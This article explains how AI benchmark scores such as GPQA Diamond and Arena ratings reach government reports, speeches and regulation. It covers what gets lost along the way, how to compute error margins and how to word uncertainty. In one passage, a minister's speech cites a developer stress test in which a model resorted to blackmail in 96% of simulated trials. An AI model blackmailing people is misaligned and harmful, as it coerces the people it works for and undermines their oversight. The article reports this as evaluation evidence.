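# Benchmark evidence in government reports, legislative hearings and regulation

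## How a test score reaches a policy document

Governments, parliaments and regulators use test scores as evidence of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. A score may appear in a scientific report that ministers commissioned, a briefing for legislators, a speech, or the criteria of a law. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Evaluation is the broader term for any structured test of a model, including benchmarks, probing by experts and trials with human participants. Officials who quote a score have usually not run the test. They take the number from a publication whose writers may have taken it from another, and each time, someone decides which details to keep.

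### Two benchmarks and their scoring

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test drawn from the 448 questions of GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that in the original validation, skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% after an adjustment for errors they recognised in retrospect. Diamond has 198 questions, all of which both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

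One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell the two levels apart. The UK government's published test code, Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, prompts the model to reply with one letter from A to D in a set format and scores it on the percentage of correct letters. Random guessing yields about 25%, so that is the baseline for judging a score, not zero. A model can score below the baseline because an answer in the wrong format earns no points even if the letter is right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of developers, measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat for this reason.

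An agent benchmark tests work that takes many steps. An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, which it uses to pursue a goal with little supervision. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a bug report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the code of the project it concerns. The agent reads the files and edits the code. The task counts as solved if the edited program passes a set of automated tests, and the score is the share of tasks solved, with no partial credit. The result depends partly on the scaffolding, the software that connects the model to its tools, so two laboratories can correctly test the same model and get different scores.

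### Terms for reading a score

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, who works on AI safety, said in a conversation published by the London policy institute Chatham House that most benchmarks for agents consist of retail and airline tasks, so a high score on one of them is weak evidence about an agent in a hospital. GPQA Diamond has a milder version of this problem because choosing among four written answers is only part of scientific competence and would not be enough to qualify someone for a job as a chemist.

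Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can inflate the model's score. Epoch AI warns of it particularly for MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, because developers have trained many models on mathematical material that may overlap with the test.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a difference of two questions out of 198. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (May 2026) still describes the test as a meaningful discriminator among state-of-the-art systems. That description is now hard to defend for the top models, though the test can still rank weaker ones. Vals AI, another independent tester, has marked its GPQA page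 as archived.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing power and attempts that a tester gives a model to bring out its best performance. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Flash model scored 78.3% on GPQA Diamond when it answered directly and 82.8% when it could generate intermediate reasoning first. On SWE-bench Verified, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.6% with a single attempt and 67.2% with multiple attempts.

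A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. The 65% for experts is a baseline for the full GPQA, so a writer who sets it beside a model's Diamond score is comparing results on different sets of questions. The original validators' answers on Diamond can't serve as a baseline either, because the makers selected questions that both experts had answered correctly.

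A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the most capable systems a time horizon on software tasks of just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, based on measurements from 2025. A time horizon is close to meaningless without its success rate, since the figure for the same systems is about five times longer at 50% than at 80%.

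### From a results table to a speech

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on GPQA Diamond, for example, originated with its developer, Google DeepMind, whose results table lists the model at 86.4% on a single attempt, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 83.3% and four other rivals. The company, which had a product to sell, chose the benchmarks, the rivals and the settings. It also disclosed a fair amount in the notes. For an earlier version of the model, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* says that all the rivals' scores came from the rivals themselves, and that where a Grok model has two scores, the higher one reflects a majority vote over 64 answers.

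Such notes matter for the ranking. R&D World, a trade publication, reported 84.8% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with multiple attempts and 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. Without the number of attempts, the percentages appear to rank Claude first, which the test did not establish. The model version can also get lost, because Google used the name Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the release that scored 84.0% and the one that scored 86.4%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* has a similar note below its headline coding score, stating that the company ran a fixed subset of 477 SWE-bench tasks.

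Epoch AI makes the next choices in compiling its Benchmarking Hub, a database that combines its own test runs with results from outside sources. Epoch says it started with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated and in frequent use. It gives priority to leading models from the main laboratories, and adds models from outside the United States, models with downloadable weights and models for which it can estimate the training computation. For GPQA Diamond, it runs most models 16 times with the same style of prompt. This step adds detail, because Epoch stores the prompt, response and score for every question. The database leaves out results that Epoch cannot reproduce, including results for models that a company uses only internally and, for the benchmarks Epoch runs itself, scores that a developer obtained with its own special settings.

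Epoch AI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8%, with a standard error of 2.6 points, against the developer's 86.4%. It made the same comparison for eight developers' models and found no statistically significant differences. This is reassuring about gross exaggeration but weaker evidence about small exaggerations, because with an error of that size a claim would have to be about five points too high for the difference to be statistically significant. The sample also has only one model per developer. For a model outside the sample, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic claimed 65%, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, since those who report scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's answers are).

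The *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research for policymakers that began with the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, uses Epoch's data from the Hub to chart leading systems' scores from April 2023 to November 2025. Bengio and colleagues chose the period and four benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, and the mathematics tests MATH and FrontierMath). The caption names the tests and credits Epoch, but readers have to go back to the Hub to find the prompts or the number of runs.

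The chart draws on an independent tester, but the text beside it draws directly on a developer. Bengio and colleagues write that leading models achieve "over 80% on graduate-level science tests (GPQA)", citing the Gemini Team's own technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which an asterisk marks as industry-affiliated. A civil servant who quotes the sentence is therefore quoting Google indirectly. The choice of source matters little here, because 86.4% and 84.8% are both over 80%. But the sentence leaves out the model's name, the fact that the score came from a single attempt, and the word "Diamond". Without that word, readers have no warning that the 65% expert baseline comes from a different set of questions.

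Press officers, trade bodies and speechwriters make the final selection, and they tend to keep the comparison with humans and leave out the test. The launch release, which the Australian news agency AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), states that AI systems "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks". It gives no score, model or test for the claim. *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a briefing from the British technology trade association techUK, repeats the phrase almost word for word. A reader of either could reasonably conclude that AI now does science better than scientists with doctorates, but the GPQA evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

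Two documents can also use the phrase "PhD-level" while relying on entirely different tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute has written that models "have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology", based on its own testing. That testing includes tasks in which models write laboratory protocols, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Speeches may leave out even the comparison. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the UK government in the House of Lords in January 2026, cited the AI Security Institute for "a sharp rise in AI capabilities over the past 18 months", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). In *AI Safety Forum*, Australia's assistant minister for technology, Charlton, cited the *International AI Safety Report* and its more than 100 experts but gave no benchmark score. Such details can fit in a single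 sentence, as they do in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article for general readers that names GPQA Diamond, describes its questions, and gives scores of about 75% in December 2024 and 85% at the time of writing.

### What policymakers use scores for

The importance of the missing details depends on what the policymaker wants the score to support. Policy documents cite scores for at least four purposes, and evidence that is adequate for one can be nearly useless for another.

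The least demanding use of a test score is to describe progress. This requires at least two dated scores from the same test under similar conditions, and a test that still has room at the top. The sentence in Transformer roughly meets these conditions. So does a finding in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier. Construct validity matters less here than one might expect, because even a narrow test can show that something is changing quickly, though not how far the change extends beyond the test. If elicitation changes between the two dates, the scores are no longer comparable, since part of the rise may come from extra attempts or computing power. Once the test is saturated, scores level off whether or not the models are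 still improving.

A warning of danger needs a link from the test to a harmful act. Making a weapon takes more than knowing the answers to chemistry questions. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, provides more direct evidence. The UK press release claims in a single sentence both that systems outperform PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and that they help non-experts succeed at laboratory work. The second claim is more alarming, and no knowledge test can establish it. Elicitation also matters differently here. Someone describing progress can use ordinary settings as long as they stay constant, but someone assessing danger wants to find the most that a determined user could get out of the model. A low score is weak reassurance because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, performance depends so much on the prompt and the examples that it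 is difficult to prove that a system cannot do something dangerous.

Charlton said in his speech that a model used blackmail in 96% of trials in a developer's stress test. He added that the test was a deliberately engineered simulation and that nobody had observed such behaviour in the real world. With that qualification, the figure is fair evidence that the behaviour can occur, but listeners who heard only the figure might take it for the rate at which AI systems blackmail people, which the experiment did not measure.

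Comparing countries requires the same tester, the same settings and models of similar date. The Decoder (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found a narrowing gap between the United States and China. On GPQA Diamond, the size of any such gap depends on which Chinese model is used, and even on which version. Google DeepMind's table gives the 28 May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 a score of 81.0%, about five points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch's comparison lists a "DeepSeek R1" with a self-reported score of 71.5%, almost fifteen points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both scores are probably correct for their respective versions, so a briefing that names only "DeepSeek R1" could report either gap. Comparing each country's best model also reveals little about how widely its firms and public services use AI, which may be what the minister wanted to know.

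The most demanding use of a test score is to decide whom a law covers, as when the EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable or far-reaching models. Near a legal threshold, a small difference in how a model is tested can change its developer's obligations. If a law had set the threshold at 60% on GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been covered on Anthropic's figure and exempt on Epoch's. A developer benefits from a high score in a results table, but where a high score brings duties it benefits from a low one, which it could get without falsifying anything by using a plain prompt and a single attempt. A regulator would therefore have to specify the version of the test, the settings and who runs it. It would also need a procedure for replacing the test after saturation, when the threshold no longer distinguishes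 the models it was meant to single out.

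## What a policy document should state beside a score

A briefing has no room for a whole technical report, so its writer has to decide which details of a test to keep. Eight of them let a reader judge the score without going back to the source:

1. The model, the version of the benchmark and the date of the test.
2. Who ran the test, and whether they are independent of the developer.
3. The number of tasks and runs, with an error margin.
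4. The elicitation, including whether the model's safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) were on.
5. The human baseline, with who the people were and the conditions they worked under.
6. Known faults in the test, such as contamination, saturation or errors in the answer key.
7. The real-world claim that the score supports, and the claim that readers might wrongly draw from it.
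8. The document's evidence cutoff, the date after which it takes in no new findings.

A writer can copy most of these items from the source. The exceptions are the real-world claim, which requires the writer's own judgement, and the evidence cutoff, which describes the policy document rather than the test.

### What goes wrong when a detail is missing

A policy document should give a benchmark's exact name, because without it readers compare results from different tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for reporting test results and applies it to about 102,000 published scores. Its example of a misleading label is a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH". The score comes from MATH-500, a smaller set of problems, so it isn't directly comparable with another model's score on the full benchmark.

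If the document doesn't say who ran the test, readers can't tell whether anyone has checked the developer's figure. Usually nobody has published a check, because only one party reports a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in the database. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Those 94 cases are weaker evidence of unreliable scores than they appear, because Reuel and colleagues apply the 5% threshold to tests of every size, and a gap that large can arise by chance on a small test. The label "self-reported" also needs care, because Epoch AI's comparison of eight developers' claims had no GPQA score from Mistral for its model and used an outside evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed.

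The number of runs matters most for agents. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who had tested 14 leading models in over 500 benchmark runs report that an agent often succeeds at a task once and fails it the next time under the same conditions. A score of 70% can therefore describe an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks, or one that might fail any task on a given run. An official could assign people the tasks that the first agent always fails, but couldn't tell in advance which tasks the second would fail.

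Safeguards can change what a score means. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Results from such a model indicate what someone could do after defeating the safeguards, and may overstate what an ordinary customer could do. With safeguards on, a low score may only mean that the model refused to answer. Other settings are usually missing. In the *Evaluation Cards* database, 93.9% of results lack the temperature, and no result for an agent benchmark includes the limits set for the run.

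Without a human baseline, readers can easily mistake a percentage for a school mark. The best models correctly answer about 67% of the 600 questions in DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the US government centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A security official can't tell whether 67% is alarming without knowing how a chemist, or a novice with a search engine, would score.

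Faults in a test can also make a good model look bad. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Because of these errors, an agent could solve a task, report confidence in its answer and then lose marks for overconfidence. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own success. A policy writer need not audit the test but should mention published faults, including those found by validity reviews.

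If a document leaves out the real-world claim, readers may supply their own. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a caseworker who checks its output but unfit to decide cases alone, and the Princeton researchers want evaluators to state that distinction. Readers can also draw conclusions from a missing score. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, looked for public results from 12 organisations that India's government supports and found that only one, Sarvam AI, published them across several fields. A ministry could mistake that for a lack of capable models when it may only be a lack of published tests.

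A policy document should state its evidence cutoff so that its scores don't mislead readers as it ages. Agarwal and Jain collected their data in August 2026 and call it a snapshot. The best frontier score they report on GPQA Diamond is 94.1%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who has since seen GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% can tell from the date why it is missing.

### Calculating the error margin

When each task is simply right or wrong, a writer can calculate an approximate 95% interval from the score and the number of tasks. If *p* is the proportion correct and *n* the number of tasks, the interval is

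*p* ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one set of questions to another. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough that, over many repetitions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. For a score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 198 gives 0.00081, the square root of that is 0.0284, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.056. The score is therefore 80% plus or minus 5.6 percentage points, or roughly 74% to 86%.

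The calculation treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. In its *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance across such a pool "generalized accuracy" and performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy". The formula gives too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy, because the questions in the test are fixed. Generalized accuracy is almost always the relevant measure for policy documents, because policymakers are interested in performance beyond those particular 198 questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evidence that model A beat model B on this test may not establish that A is better at science questions in general.

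Repeated runs reduce a score's margin of error less than a writer might expect, because they average out the model's inconsistency but add no new questions to the sample. Epoch AI usually runs the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond 16 times, which produces 3,168 answers. Entering 3,168 in the formula instead of 198 would wrongly shrink the margin on an 80% score to 1.4 points. For GPT-5, which Epoch AI measured at 84.5%, the simple formula with 198 questions gives a standard error of 2.6 points, and Epoch's own figure is 2.2.

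The formula fails for scores near 100%. With 196 of 198 answers correct, it puts the upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software includes, gives about 96.4% to 99.7%.

All of this concerns sampling error, which depends on which questions the test contains and how the model happened to answer them, rather than validity. Suppose a model would get 70% on questions it had never seen, but its training data contained the answers to 66 of the 198. It would get those 66 right and about 92 of the others, for a score of 80%. The interval of 74% to 86% would exclude the model's real ability, and more runs would only narrow it around the inflated score. The interval also doesn't show whether multiple-choice questions measure scientific competence.

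NIST's general policy on measurement calls for listing every component of uncertainty. Nobody has a formula for most of the components that matter in AI testing, so a policy document has to describe them in words.

### Putting uncertainty into words

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have fixed the meaning of common probability words. The table gives the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the "probability yardstick" that UK intelligence assessors use, and the terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US agencies.

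| IPCC | UK yardstick | US directive |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain, 99–100% | Almost certain, 95–100% | Almost certain, 95–99% |
| Very likely, 90–100% | Highly likely, 80–90% | Very likely, 80–95% |
| Likely, 66–100% | Likely, 55–75% | Likely, 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, 33–66% | Realistic possibility, 40–50% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% |
| Unlikely, 0–33% | Unlikely, 25–35% | Unlikely, 20–45% |
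| Very unlikely, 0–10% | Highly unlikely, 10–20% | Very unlikely, 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% | Remote chance, 0–5% | Almost no chance, 1–5% |

The scales differ enough to cause confusion. A 40% chance is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "unlikely" on the American one. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". The British scale has gaps between its ranges, so it has no term for some probabilities, such as 78%.

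The IPCC and both intelligence systems also separate likelihood from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence is. The IPCC bases confidence on the amount and quality of evidence and how far experts agree. The US directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. The separation is useful for AI tests because a tester can measure a score precisely and still have poor evidence about the real world. Writers should apply these terms to their conclusions about the real world, which need their own evidence, and not to the score itself. For example, a score of 80% on a chemistry test does not mean that a model is "highly likely" to help someone make a weapon.

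Readers do not always interpret a term as a document defines it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even among volunteers who had those definitions in front of them, and varied with the volunteers' own views on climate change. In 2014, Budescu and colleagues published a larger study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. People everywhere read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the term brought their answers closer to the definitions.

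Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), tested the American terms on 924 people online. Without guidance, 32% of interpretations matched the official range, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the word. Neither a clickable table nor a pop-up that appeared when readers hovered over the word substantially improved the match. The participants were members of the public, and ministers and their advisers may have more practice. Still, adding the range takes only a few characters, and a glossary at the back of a report is probably a waste of effort. Even with the range in brackets, about a third of interpretations fell outside it, so a writer should also avoid basing a recommendation on the difference between neighbouring terms.

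### Current guidance on reporting

NIST has the most detailed official guidance on benchmark scores, in two documents of different standing. The first, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a draft that NIST released on 30 January 2026 for comment until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In the reporting part, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share the details and data of the test, and qualify their claims. The practices are voluntary, and NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff.

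The second document, NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), was published in final form in February 2026. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and tests a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, using 22 language models and three benchmarks. This method gives narrower margins of error than the simple formula, but it rests on more assumptions and needs the result for every question, which a policy writer seldom has. It also helps evaluators find suspect questions. On GPQA Diamond, the difficulty that question writers had assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the language models.

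The titles and status of these documents are easy to get wrong, so they are worth checking before citing. The reference list of *Evaluation Cards* gives AI 800-2 the title of AI 800-1, NIST's guidance on misuse. The centre responsible has also changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST has two related drafts on other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers assessments that an organisation designs around its own use of AI, and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on uplift for comment in November 2026.

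The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a joint testing network run by the European Union and nine governments, including that of the United States. Its *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, builds on the NIST draft and adds advice on elicitation for independent testers. It advises them to record every change they make to a prompt, why they made it and how it affected the score. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so policy writers still have no official instructions for the hardest part of their job.

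### Proposals for compulsory disclosure

The argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary reporting has produced little. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks against a list of 28 fields and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information, the equivalent of three fields. For models that both the developer and an outsider had tested, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries. Some of those gaps may come from the database, since a field can also be empty because nobody recorded what the developer published. *Evaluation Cards* is itself voluntary and imposes no penalty beyond showing readers what is missing.

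Governments have begun to require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It does not specify an error margin or a number of runs. Governments could also use public funding to encourage disclosure. Agarwal and Jain argue that India should consider disclosure of benchmark results when it evaluates the AI programmes it funds.

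Requiring disclosure by law has drawbacks. Reuel and colleagues point out that checklists duplicate work that developers already do for their own documentation, and a duty to publish test questions would make contamination worse. A law could avoid the second problem by requiring the settings, the number of tasks and the margin while leaving the questions private. Governments need no such law for their own publications, because a department could add the eight items to its house style.

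### Rewriting a bare sentence

The launch release for the *International AI Safety Report* stated that AI systems "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks". A briefing with a cutoff of November 2025 could replace the sentence with this:

> In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation independent of the developer, measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 84.8% (plus or minus about 5 points) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Epoch normally runs the test 16 times with a standard prompt. Its published comparison does not state the exact release of the model, the day of the test or whether safeguards were on. Specialists scored 65% on the larger set that these questions come from, so the comparison with people is only approximate. The questions are public, and the model may have been trained on some of them. The result is evidence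 that the model can answer difficult written science questions when given four options, but not that it can plan or carry out research. This briefing covers evidence up to November 2025.

The new version omits the claim that AI exceeded the experts. It also states which details are missing from the source, which is more useful to the reader than leaving them unmentioned and may prompt someone to ask Epoch. In a speech, the minister could say, "In independent tests last year, a leading AI model got about 85% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, which is impressive but is not the same as doing science." The other details can go in a footnote to the published text.

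## Taking statistics from the Stanford AI Index

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It has tracked the field since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026 and covers topics from technical performance to public opinion. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) says that governments, research institutions and companies worldwide rely on the index. It appeals to officials because its opening pages sum up in one sentence how good AI has become and in another how far China is behind.

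### Who produces it

A small Stanford team compiles the Index under a steering committee made up mostly of academics. The committee also includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, and the supporting partners include Google, OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all appear in the rankings. The institute describes the Index as independent, and these ties are not evidence that a company influenced a score. But a chart published by Stanford can still rely on a test that isn't independent of the developer, so a policy document has to check the test behind each figure.

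### Where the scores come from

The methods appendix has only one paragraph on benchmarks, compared with more than a page on how the team counts patents. The paragraph lists the sources of the scores (leaderboards, public repositories, and companies' papers, blog posts and product releases) but gives no rule for choosing the tests. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter that contains the scores, adds only that its main comparison uses tasks that testers can evaluate in a structured way, and that these tasks may not capture what real deployment requires.

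The AI Index compiles other people's results. Its charts for GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and OSWorld (a test in which agents operate a real computer) draw on Epoch AI. All the finance and law charts come from Vals AI, and the comparison of the United States and China comes from Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. The Index states that it assumes companies' own figures are accurate, but the same chapter reports that outside testers have documented models doing worse than their developers claimed. The assumption is therefore a working convention, and a reader who sees only the chart won't know about it.

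Readers also can't tell from a credit to Epoch AI who ran a test, because Epoch's database includes both its own runs and outside results. The Index's 66.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 on OSWorld could have come from either.

### How it draws the human line

The Index's best-known kind of chart puts many benchmarks on one scale by dividing the best model's score each year by a human score on the same test:

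relative performance = (best model's score ÷ human baseline) × 100

A value of 105% means that the model scored 5% higher than the human baseline, not 5 percentage points higher. On GPQA Diamond, the best score for 2025 was 93.0% and the expert baseline is 81.2%, so the model was about 12 points ahead, or at about 115% of the experts' level. On OSWorld, the model scored 66.3% and computer science students scored roughly 72%, which puts the model at about 92% of the students' level.

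Dividing a model's score by the human baseline hides how well the humans did. On LongBench v2, a test of understanding long documents, experts with a 15-minute limit scored 53.7% and the best model scored 57.7%. The formula would put the model at 107% of human level, although it got more than 40% of the questions wrong and the experts were short of time.

The Index's 81.2% human baseline for GPQA Diamond comes from the validators whose answers were used to select its questions, so it isn't a reliable estimate of what a fresh group of scientists would score. If the set included only questions those validators answered correctly, they should have scored near 100%. The lower figure may be because Diamond also includes questions where an expert recognised a mistake afterwards.

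The chapter's sentence also leaves out the version and settings behind the model's score. According to the chapter, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass the baseline, at 87.7% in late 2024, but Google's later results table listed o3 at 83.3%, only two points above the baseline. A different version or different settings might explain the gap.

### From the chapter to the opening takeaways

The front of the Index condenses about 400 pages into 15 takeaways, which are the easiest sentences for a briefing writer to copy. Comparing four of their claims with the technical chapter shows what the takeaways leave out.

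| Claim in the takeaways | Result in the chapter | What the short version loses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline in a year | The leading system solved 76.8% of tasks in February 2026 | The score itself and the size of the baseline |
| The top US model leads by 2.7% | 1,503 points against 1,464 on Arena | The fact that the points come from users' votes |
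| Agents fail roughly one in three attempts on structured benchmarks | The best agent completed 66.3% of OSWorld tasks, and the best on GAIA, a test of general assistants, reached 74.5% | The fact that these are the best agents, and the difference between tests |
| The top model reads clocks correctly 50.1% of the time | GPT-5.4 High scored 50.6% in March 2026 | The model's name, its settings and half a point |

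The coding claim is the easiest to misquote. Without the words "of the human baseline", it means that AI solves nearly every task in the test, when the leading system failed almost a quarter of them. The chapter's overview comes close to this error. It reports a rise "from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025" and mentions the human baseline only in the surrounding text. Neither passage gives the baseline as a number, though a baseline of about 80% would reconcile the near-100% figure with the leading system's score. OpenAI had also found faulty test cases in this benchmark before the edition appeared.

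The discrepancy in the clock figure is small and has no policy consequence, but the web summary of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) repeats the 50.1%. Anyone who checks the takeaway against the website will therefore find the same figure.

### The gap between the United States and China

The narrowing gap that The Decoder reported is measured with ratings from Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Arena converts many such votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The AI Index gives the 39-point difference as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464.

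That percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero on a chess-style scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, no vote would change, but the "gap" would fall to 1.6%. What matters is the difference in points, *d*. On the standard chess scale, ignoring ties, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a difference of 39 points, this gives about 56%. A minister could accurately say that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100, which is easier to picture than 2.7%.

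The edition also gives three different accounts of the Chinese lead. The section on the two countries puts DeepSeek-R1 five points behind the leading US model in February 2025. The next page says DeepSeek "briefly matched and surpassed" the top US systems that month, and the takeaways say the two countries have "traded the lead multiple times". All three could be true of different days, so a document that says China took the lead should cite the day and the rating.

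Arena votes don't establish who has the more capable model. Stanford HAI warns that users' preferences may not align with correctness. It also cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) suggesting that a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to the site, since developers can test or swap model variants outside the public record. "The performance gap has effectively closed" is therefore a fair summary of the Arena results, but it is weak evidence for claims about, for example, military applications.

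### The case for relying on it, and the case against

For most general statements, the Index is a reasonable source. It is free, has named authors and a stable citation, and comes out yearly, which suits annual strategies and budget papers. The institute publishes the data behind every chart. An official who chose a figure from dozens of leaderboards would be suspected of picking the convenient one, whereas the Index's editors chose theirs without knowing what the briefing would argue. The edition also includes unwelcome findings, such as robots' success rate of only 12% on household tasks, alongside the impressive ones.

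The AI Index's yearly schedule is a drawback because benchmark scores can change a lot between editions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on work in a computer's command line, the best score rose from 20% in February 2025 to 77.3% in early 2026, so a figure from one edition can be more than 50 points out of date before the next. The 2026 edition covers results only up to early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since beaten the top GPQA Diamond score it lists.

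The AI Index rarely gives margins of error for benchmark scores. Its chart for TaxEval, a test of more than 1,500 tax questions, ranks 15 models by scores given to two decimal places, with about three points between first and last. By the simple formula, each score has a margin of error of roughly two points, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. The chapter reports that audits have criticised popular benchmarks for omitting statistical significance.

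The editors concede much of this. Co-chairs Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault write in their opening message that leading laboratories are disclosing less and that independent testing does not always confirm developers' reports. The methods paragraph includes a warning that newer models may have surpassed the scores in the chapter. These warnings are general, so readers have to work out which charts are affected and make the corrections themselves. On balance, the Index is good enough for describing a trend over several years, but it is too imprecise for a comparison that depends on a few points. For that, a writer should go to the original test.

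### When two reports share a supplier

When an Index figure agrees with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is often because both used Epoch AI, so one may not independently confirm the other. The safety report's main capability chart covers four benchmarks and takes its data from Epoch's Benchmarking Hub. The Index's charts for two of those benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, use the same source. The Index also uses Epoch's data for topics other than test scores. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) uses Epoch's curated list of notable models to examine where leading systems come from, and the Index's estimates of carbon emissions take some of their training times from Epoch.

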